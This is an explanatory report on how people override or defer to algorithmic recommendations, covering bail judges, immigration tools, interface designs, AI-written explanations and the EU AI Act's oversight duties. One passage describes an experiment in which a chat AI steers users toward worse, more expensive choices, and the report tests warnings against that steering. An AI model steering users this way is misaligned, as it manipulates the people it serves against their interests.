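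On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained about IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) summarises the complaint. Privacy International argues that IPIC's "design nudges" discourage proper scrutiny, and that the tool processes sensitive data without adequately justifying this or informing the people concerned. It wants the ICO to make the Home Office stop processing data with the tool, or at least use it lawfully.

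The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Reviewers can only accept or reject its recommendation. Officials used it for 1,768 reviews between May and August 2023.

The Home Office had refused to disclose more about IPIC, saying that migrants could use the details to "game" the system. Computer Weekly asked the Home Office about the complaint, but its article, *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, includes no reply. The article reports that the ICO is investigating and could ban unlawful use of the tools. After an earlier complaint from Privacy International, the ICO found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive its GPS tagging of asylum seekers was.

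Privacy International bases its argument about nudges on how the tool works, not on a measurement of what officials do with it. The experiments make it plausible that requiring reasons only for rejections raises acceptance, but they don't show by how much. A high acceptance rate wouldn't be enough to establish an effect, just as it wasn't for VioGén. The Home Office could measure the effect by randomly assigning some officials to explain only their rejections and others to explain both acceptances and rejections.

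### Should only overrides need a reason?

The argument for requiring reasons only for overrides is that overrides can let an individual's whims and prejudices into a decision. Judges in Kentucky and the workers in Green and Chen's study both departed from a model's answer more harshly for Black defendants than for white ones. If officials have to write down why they override, a supervisor can look for such patterns and question weak reasons. Developers can also learn what the model tends to miss. The requirement adds little work if overrides are rare, and it should improve decisions if the default is usually right and people depart from it for weak reasons.

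The argument against requiring a reason is that officials may keep an answer they doubt because agreeing is quicker and safer. Managers may then take the higher match rate as proof that the model is good. The office also collects reasons for rejecting the model's answers but none for accepting them. If an override goes wrong, the official's written reason can be criticised, whereas an official who accepted a bad recommendation without reading it leaves no record of her reasoning. Some good overrides also rest on knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an impression from a telephone call.

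How much a requirement discourages overrides depends on how demanding the reason is and who will read it. Kentucky's judges had to say only a few words and kept overriding the default most of the time, while Allegheny County's screeners need a supervisor's approval to screen out a high-risk report. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a Polish case in which fear of scrutiny seems to have mattered a good deal. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared questions from higher authorities.

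The EDPS briefing argues that staff can control a system only if they don't fear the consequences of overriding it. Yet it also says they might have to explain why they reject an output, and may need training to do so. It doesn't suggest that they give reasons for accepting one.

It also matters which decision requires a reason. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for denying release, and clinicians in the antibiotic trial had to give one for giving a drug. Both had to justify intervening, whereas an official using IPIC may have to justify not intervening. If the aim is to protect people from unjustified state action, an office could require reasons whenever officials choose the more intrusive option, whether or not the software recommended it. That option would still be harder to choose, but because of its effect on the person concerned.

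Requiring a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it removes the difference in effort, and Tao and colleagues' results are a good argument for doing so. But it takes more time. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, would reject 20 of them, and needs three minutes to write a reason. Explaining only the rejections takes her an hour, and explaining every decision takes three. With that much to write, she would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

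A less time-consuming alternative is to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agrees with the algorithm, so that she can't avoid the question by agreeing. With a 10% sample, she would write about six reasons a day, which would take 18 minutes.

If the question appears before she decides, she may think harder about those six cases and no harder about the other 54. If it appears afterwards, she has some reason to think harder about all 60, because she could be questioned about any of them, but she may invent a justification for a choice she has already made. None of the experiments above tested either timing.

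The EDPS warns that when offices review only a sample of decisions that have already taken effect, the harm may be done before anyone looks at the case, and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. An office could ask for reasons on the same basis, for instance in every case that could lead to detention and in one in ten of the others.

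## Are decisions better when people depart from the default?

An override improves a decision only if the person has relevant information that the model lacks and can tell when it matters. Telling when it matters is often harder than having the information. A judge may learn that a defendant has a steady job, which the risk score leaves out. But if she releases everyone with a steady job, she will also release some people whose high risk scores were correct.

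In an invented example, a tool recommends jail or release for ten defendants. It is wrong only about defendants 2, 5 and 9. Four judges each override three of its recommendations.

| | Overrides | Tool's mistakes among them | Correct decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2, 5, 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Judge B | 2, 5, 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Judge C | 2, 7, 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Judge D | 1, 7, 8 | 0 | 4 |

All four judges have a match rate of 70%, but A and B improve on the tool's seven correct decisions and C and D do worse. Overriding a mistake adds a correct decision, and overriding a right answer (overcorrection) removes one, so a judge improves on the tool only if more than half her overrides fall on its mistakes. Three overrides chosen at random would leave 5.8 correct decisions on average. Improving on the tool gets harder as the tool gets more accurate. If only one recommendation in 20 is wrong,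 more than half her overrides must still fall on those rare mistakes.

Allegheny County's screeners probably made better decisions by departing from the algorithm's scores when a fault made the scores too low, because they could read the records behind them. Most officials have less information for checking a score.

### Bail judges against their risk tool

Courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this from the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

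Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) describe the setting in an earlier draft. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges released 54% of the people it would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released, so they overrode it in 18% of cases overall. (They had to make a decision either way, so the recommendation wasn't a default in the strict sense.)

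Some of these overrides don't reflect skill, because a judge may agree with the tool's ranking of who is riskier but want to jail more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimate how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Her departures from the tool's ranking helped if that number was lower among the 80 she released, and hurt if it was higher.

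Some of the tool's 80 will be people she jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimate how those people would have behaved if released by using the court's rota, which assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge faced a similar mix of people. If one judge had released everyone below a certain score, her cases would show how that whole group behaves.

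Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers estimate what such a judge would have seen. For each group, they plot every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, draw a straight line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct in 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. The researchers repeat this for different cut-offs to get the tool's expected misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

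By this measure, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the tool is much firmer than the finding that 69% did worse than chance. When the researchers drew the line in other ways, or counted only releases within three days, the share who did worse than the tool stayed between 85% and 98%, while the share who did worse than chance varied from 41% to 92%. In the 2022 draft, the share who did worse than chance fell to 8% when they counted only releases without money bail, so many judges may have ranked defendants fairly well but misjudged who could afford to pay.

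The estimates also imply that the judges jailed safer people than they released, but they are too imprecise for us to be confident of this. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and the estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the remaining 17% would have had a rate of about 9% if released. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which grows to about six points for the jailed group.

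### What marked out the better judges

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, sex, race, politics and legal training also did not predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

These comparisons define better judges generously, counting any judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the tool. In the 2022 draft, the misconduct rate under these judges was 1.5 points lower than the tool's, while the rate under the other judges was 3.5 points higher. The overall average was 2.4 points higher, so the better judges must have handled about a fifth of the cases.

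The two groups seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts available to the tool, to estimate how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits consistently. The better judges beat that estimate, which suggests that the extra information helped them, but the weaker judges fell short of it, so the information seems to have distracted them.

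One such distraction was hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a survey in which the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to substance abuse and the ability to pay bail.

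Better judges were also more likely to order drug treatment or counselling, and less likely to set money bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of their advantage may come from the treatment they ordered rather than from choosing the right people to release.

In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. It would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. But their comparison doesn't hold the release rate fixed. A tool can rank defendants well and still give bad recommendations if its designers set the cut-off too low. A judge who overrides such a tool may improve the decision by choosing a more sensible cut-off, without knowing anything more about the defendant.

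### Why two overrides worked better than unlimited ones

If most people override badly but some of their overrides are valuable, an employer could limit how many they make. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. An AI system decided how much stock each machine should receive. They randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group couldn't change the AI's decisions, one could change them freely, and one could only reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

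Compared with no overrides, free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales. If the limit had removed overrides at random, the 1.28% cut in inventory should have come with a drop in sales of about 0.78%. It didn't, so the workers must have chosen better products to override, and a further analysis by Zhao and colleagues supports this.

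A limit on overrides can improve which ones a worker makes, because she has to compare her doubts with one another. Suppose she doubts the AI's quantity for six products, and her chances of being right are 90%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. If she changes all six, she makes 3.1 good changes and 2.9 bad ones on average. If she can change only two and picks the ones she feels surest about, she makes 1.7 good changes and 0.3 bad ones on average. The limit helps even if she is overconfident about all six, as long as she ranks them in roughly the right order. If she can't tell her strong doubts from her weak ones, the limit removes good and bad overrides alike.

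Requiring a reason makes every override more work, whereas this limit leaves the first two as easy as before. The limit's weakness is that mistakes may come in clusters. When a school closes for the summer, the AI might overstock ten products in the vending machine outside, and the worker could correct only two.

The benefit was largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for products whose sales were still growing. The last result makes sense because a model has little history to learn from when a product is new. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a similar finding from a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, in which merchants who changed a planning system's advice reduced profits overall but raised them for growing products with limited past data.

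### Averaging with the model

Even someone who knows exactly when the model is missing something can still change its answer by the wrong amount. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a habit they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the model's, and give the model about the same weight whether or not they have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks.

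Suppose a shop manager and a model each forecast how many drinks the shop will sell, and the manager always averages the two forecasts. In an ordinary week, the model's forecast is right and hers is 20 too low. In another week, she knows a street festival will add 60 sales, but the model doesn't account for it.

| | Model | Manager alone | Average | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
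| Festival week | 100 | 140 | 120 | 160 |

In the ordinary week she has nothing to add to the model's forecast and should keep it, but she moves it 10 drinks in the wrong direction. In the festival week she has important information, but her forecast stays 40 drinks too close to the model's. Her weight on advice is 0.5 in both weeks, so it doesn't show that she follows the model too little in the ordinary week and too much in the festival week.

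Choosing a better weight for each week would fix the first mistake but not the second. Actual sales in the festival week are higher than both forecasts, so no average of the two can reach 160. She should start from the model's 100 and add the 60 sales she expects from the festival.

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to forecast demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined them. In a third, steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the prediction only for information the algorithm didn't have reduced error by 34%.

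These results suggest a different way to ask for human input. Asking a manager for her own forecast encourages her to average it with the model's. She could instead be asked what information she has that the model lacks, and how many sales it will add or remove. In an ordinary week, she should then have no reason to change the forecast.

### More people use the algorithm, with worse results

Another reason an employer may let people change a model's answers is that they might otherwise refuse to use it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 participants who had to make predictions with advice from either an algorithm or another person. For some participants the advice became the final answer, while others could adjust it.

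Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a study in which students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students knew that the algorithm and the human advisers were equally accurate on average. The researchers made sure that the two sources gave almost identical advice on each profile.

When the advice was final, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose it 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to intervene when the advice was far off than when it was nearly right, and tended to make smaller changes when they did, which is the opposite of what an employer would want from a human check. The student participants had only a short profile to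 work from, so they probably had little private information to contribute.

Whether the extra use is worth the lost accuracy depends on what people would do without the algorithm. In this experiment, the alternative was equally accurate human advice, so raising use by 7 percentage points couldn't improve accuracy. Suppose instead that staff make an average error of 20 points when they reject an algorithm, 15 when they follow it exactly, and 16 when they adjust its answer. If permission to adjust raises use from 66% to 73%, the overall average error rises from 16.7 to 17.1 points. If it raises use from 40% to 73%, the error falls from 18 to 17.1. Allowing slightly harmful adjustments can therefore reduce average error when many people would otherwise ignore the algorithm.

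### Overrides for reasons other than accuracy

All these studies evaluate overrides by a few measurable outcomes, such as rearrests, sales or prediction error, but officials often have other duties. *Humans in the Loop* summarises a law article that lists nine possible roles for a person in an automated system. One is improving the system's performance and accuracy, and another is acting as a backstop.

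Judges may lawfully pursue several aims at sentencing, but a tool often predicts outcomes relevant to only some of them. If we counted only new offences, a merciful sentence for a young defendant in Virginia could look like a mistake even when the judge fully understood the risk.

This defence is weaker for the bail judges, because the law in their city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Some may have pursued other aims anyway. A judge who released people for reasons unrelated to risk would do no better than chance on misconduct, just like one who tried to predict it and failed. Angelova and colleagues therefore tested several other aims the judges might have had. They found similar results when they gave serious offences more weight, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels.

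The judges also did not generally give up accuracy for racial fairness. Only about a third produced a smaller racial gap than the tool among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too. It is also hard to think of a legitimate aim that would justify detaining more people because a stranger had committed a violent crime.

People who can override an algorithm won't necessarily use that power to protect other values. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews the evidence and concludes that people mostly can't provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that oversight policies expect of them. It warns that relying on these policies creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms do.

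An office that defends overrides as merciful or fair can test that claim, for example by checking whether officials make the same exception for everyone in the same position. If many officials override for the same good reason, such as a defendant's duty to care for a child, the office could add that reason to the rule that produces the recommendation, so that it also helps defendants whose judge would not have thought of it.

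## Which interface designs change how people treat a default?

An office can change its interface even when it can't change its model or its rules. The designer decides when the model's answer appears, what text comes with it, how much the user may change it, and which cases include an answer.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a snap judgement, such as the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that hospitals use with doctors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced them to AI-assisted decisions. In the study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but in a quarter of the meals its suggestion was wrong because it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

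Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs withheld both at first. In one, workers had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how workers did on the first question, which ingredient to remove.

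| | Right, all meals | Right, meals the AI misread | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The extra forcing step cut undercorrection from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI misread, so most of the AI's harmful influence remained.

Overall accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. The 19-point gain on a quarter of the meals would have raised it by almost 5 points on its own, so workers in the forcing designs must have done about 5 points worse on the meals that the AI read correctly (67% against 72%). If those effects stayed the same and the AI were wrong in only one case in ten, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. These figures are rough, but they suggest that forcing works better with a mediocre model than with a good one.

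Forcing also slows people down and makes them like the system less. A 30-second wait on each case adds half an hour to the day of an official who handles 60. Workers found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an office that chooses software by staff preference could easily pick the version that misleads them most.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. On the misread meals, these people got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Everyone else did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the two groups gained about equally on the ingredient question alone, so the gap in benefit may be smaller than it looks.

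The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, but only one of them changes the default. When people answer first, their own answer stands if they do nothing more, whereas a button or a wait only delays the model's answer. Green and Chen's Update condition, in which people also answered first, gave the best accuracy.

Later evidence gives little support to making people press a button to see the AI's answer. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had to request its answer or were simply shown it. Asking for an answer doesn't seem to make people more critical of it, perhaps because those who ask have already decided to rely on it.

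People who answer before seeing the AI's answer may benefit less from its help. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports the results of two visual-puzzle studies from Cohen and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). In one, 27 people answered alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer, and their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. In the other, people with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, even though unaided people in that study scored only 24.6%. Those who answered first may have stuck with wrong answers, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between two small studies.

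*AI Watchdog* (August 2026) provides more direct evidence against cognitive forcing, though in a different setting. It tested warnings for people chatting with an AI that steered them towards particular choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. Without warnings, people followed the steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings that appeared at the relevant moment cut this to 53.7% when used without cognitive forcing, but made no significant difference when used with it. This doesn't show that forcing helped. It also doesn't prove that forcing made the warnings less effective, because the paper's significant comparisons were all with the group that had no warnings.

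### Explanations that change overrides without improving them

An explanation is supposed to help people see when a model is wrong. If a system that sorts job candidates highlights the words it relied on, and one of them is "she", a recruiter has an obvious reason to doubt the result.

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, by Gallaga, describes a study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants could override it. The AI's explanation highlighted job-related words such as "research" for some participants and gendered words such as "he" for others. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the rest.

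The participants' suspicion was sensible, but they had no good way to act on it because they couldn't tell from the highlighted word which predictions were wrong. A model that relies on gender will still often be right, so someone who rejects every prediction in which "she" is highlighted will reject correct answers along with the mistakes.

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found a similar reaction among people playing the role of a lender. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. Some of them presumably meant to give up profit for fairness, so accuracy is the wrong standard for those overrides. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. If an interface makes explanations optional, people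 may skip them when the contents would be awkward to know.

### Fluent reasons and the overrides they discourage

Language models can produce a paragraph of reasons for any answer. In September 2026 the trade press reported that such paragraphs make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. One of the articles, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), quotes a paper's claim that written explanations "suppress productive overrides". The paper is based on a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful inventions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of the experiment.

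In one experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. With either kind of help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those working alone.

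A rationale did not change how often screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds, which they could check against the application. When the grounds were subjective, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible to this as other screeners.

More compliance is welcome if the recommendations are good, so the quality of the resulting decisions matters too. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that screeners made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without it, but that adding rationales did not improve quality further. In the 2026 version that Wright quotes, only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and rationales led screeners to reject more entries that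 an independent expert panel would have let through. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without making decisions better.

Lane and colleagues tracked mouse movements and found that screeners who clicked more on an objective "fail" recommendation were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. These screeners may have used the rationale to argue against the recommendation, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for a way to justify their disagreement.

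A laboratory experiment found a similar result with tasks that didn't involve expert taste. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no style made them more accurate.

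This is a little surprising, because the AI was right about 70% of the time. If explanations had made people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, accuracy should have risen by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would cancel the gain. A 2-point gain would also be hard to detect with 80 people in each group.

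These effects predate language models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations raised reliance on an AI even when it was wrong. Professionals can be affected too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

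### When an explanation helps

The results change when the reader can check the explanation. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school entrance test, helped by an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a probability got 47.0%. Those who saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself.

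On the visual puzzles, the order was reversed. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a written explanation and 37.5% when it gave a probability. With about 20 people in each group, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). SmarterArticles notes that the first version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title, and that the revised version dropped that phrase and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

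A likely reason for the contrast is the effort of checking. If an explanation says that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can look back at the argument and see whether it does. To check a verbal account of a pattern of shapes, the reader first has to translate it back into shapes, and most people won't bother. SmarterArticles cites a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues that supports this idea. In five studies with 731 people solving mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when they made it easier to check the AI.

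People may also read an explanation in place of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were meant to judge. People liked the explanations but accepted the AI's advice as often as they did without them.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that listed evidence for and against each option but recommended none. Decisions didn't improve significantly, and people made little use of the evidence. A more promising design compares the AI's answer with the one the user would probably have given and explains the difference. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with 628 people and found that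 it taught them to decide better on their own without reducing accuracy. That matters for overrides in the long run, because people who have learned the task are better equipped to challenge a wrong default.

### Letting people adjust the prediction

All the designs so far try to make people more critical of a model. Other designers have the opposite problem, because people refuse to use a model that predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are much more willing to use a model if they can alter its output. They asked 288 people to predict 20 students' rankings on a maths test. Most participants first had to choose between a statistical model's predictions and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles.

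Participants didn't want much control over the model's predictions. Those who could change a prediction by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 4.7 on average. In a further study, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people chose the model.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 online participants and a new task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour.

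| What participants could do | Chose the model | Average error (bicycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Take its predictions or leave them | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Adjust them by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| See them and adjust them freely | No choice to make | 100.0 |
| Model alone | | About 80 |

Half the participants also saw charts explaining how the model used the weather, the time of day and other factors. The charts had no significant effect on whether participants chose the model (63.9% with the charts, 60.2% without), and they mattered less than being able to change the model's answer.

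Permission to adjust the model improved the average prediction here, although the adjustments themselves probably made predictions worse. Suppose that people who accepted the fixed model had its error of 80. For the first row to average 128.3, those who refused it must have been off by about 179. If those who refused the model in the second row were equally inaccurate, those who accepted it there were off by about 85. Under these assumptions, adjusting added roughly 5 bicycles to the error of the model's users, but permission to adjust led almost a quarter of participants to use the model instead of refusing it, which reduced their error from about 179 to about 85.

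The benefit comes entirely from that exchange, and it requires people who would otherwise have done without the model. With a pre-filled form there are few such people, because everyone sees the model's answer whether they want it or not. The third row is the closest to that situation. Those participants did better than the other two groups and still missed by 20 more than the model would have alone. For an office that already puts a prediction in every form, making it easier to adjust may only add errors, unless staff know things that the model doesn't. (Adjustment also lowered accuracy in Sele and Chugunova's experiment.)

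Sixty-eight of the 280 people had a smaller error than the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues found that limiting the size of adjustments gave better long-term results than allowing free adjustment. Such a limit stops people from making a good prediction much worse, but it also prevents them from fixing a very large error, which a fault like the one in Allegheny County's tool can cause.

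### Filling in only the confident answers

A designer can also fill in the answer when the model is confident and leave the field blank when it isn't. People then have to decide without a suggested answer in the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Allegheny County's tool works similarly, preselecting a decision only for some of the highest and lowest scores.

Whether the blank helps depends on how people do without a default. Take 100 cases. The model is confident in 80, of which it gets 76 right, and unsure in 20, of which it gets 12 right. Staff who see a filled-in answer correct a quarter of the wrong ones and leave the right ones alone. If every field is filled in, they end up with 77 right answers among the confident cases and 14 among the unsure ones, or 91 in all. If the 20 unsure fields are blank, the total depends on how often staff are right alone:

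| Staff accuracy alone on the unsure cases | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 89 |
| 70% | 91 |
| 80% | 93 |

Leaving the field blank helps only above 70%. Cases that are hard for the model may well be hard for people too, so a designer should measure how well people handle them before relying on human judgement.

Leaving uncertain fields blank also does nothing about the four high-confidence mistakes. Staff may grow less likely to catch them, because 95% of the answers they now see filled in are right. The design depends on the model's confidence matching how often it is right. If the model assigns high confidence to wrong answers, the form will fill them in. The probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study came straight from the model, and nobody had checked them against its accuracy. Staff may also take a blank as a hint, and McLaughlin and Spiess's theory of withheld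 recommendations has the same problem.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. Its software, Modiste, decides case by case whether to show a person the model's answer. It starts with no information about her and assumes a 50% chance of error with each kind of help. After each case, it records what help she had and whether she was right. For a new case, one version finds the most similar earlier cases, calculates her error rate with and without the model's answer, and picks the option with the lower rate, with some allowance for trying options it has seldom used. Someone strong in biology and weak in maths would gradually stop seeing the model's answers to biology questions.

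This goes further than a confidence threshold because it accounts for the person's skill as well as the model's. In simulations it helped most when people had different strengths, and otherwise did about as well as the best single kind of help. Bhatt and colleagues then tested it with 80 people and concluded that it can be useful in practice. But the software has to receive the right answer soon after every decision, which is possible in a quiz but not in a bail court for the people it jails.

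Organisations are using simpler versions. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates each application's chance of reaching the next round and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". The "To Review" label directs staff's time towards some applications and, by implication, away from the rest. Finding out how "Pass" and "Fail" affect staff's judgement would require hiding those labels in a random sample of applications.

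### What Article 14 asks of designers

European Union law will govern some of these design choices. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

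These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as policing, migration and the courts, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

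A pre-filled answer that the user can change with one click seems compatible with the right to override. VioGén's rule that officers could raise a risk level but never lower it looks much harder to defend. A form that requires a reason only for rejections falls in between, because it allows the override but discourages it.

A notice saying that people tend to rely too much on software would arguably meet the requirement to make users aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily correct the bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

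Cognitive forcing serves the article's purpose better than a notice, though the article doesn't require it and users dislike it. The duty to make output interpretable will probably push companies towards written explanations, which made MIT Solve's screeners more likely to follow the algorithm's answer. A company that wants to meet both duties should offer explanations that users can check against the case in front of them, and test whether users check them.

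It could run that test by planting wrong answers and counting how many of them users catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a system whose users miss two thirds of its errors might still comply if they had been warned and had a button to reject an answer.
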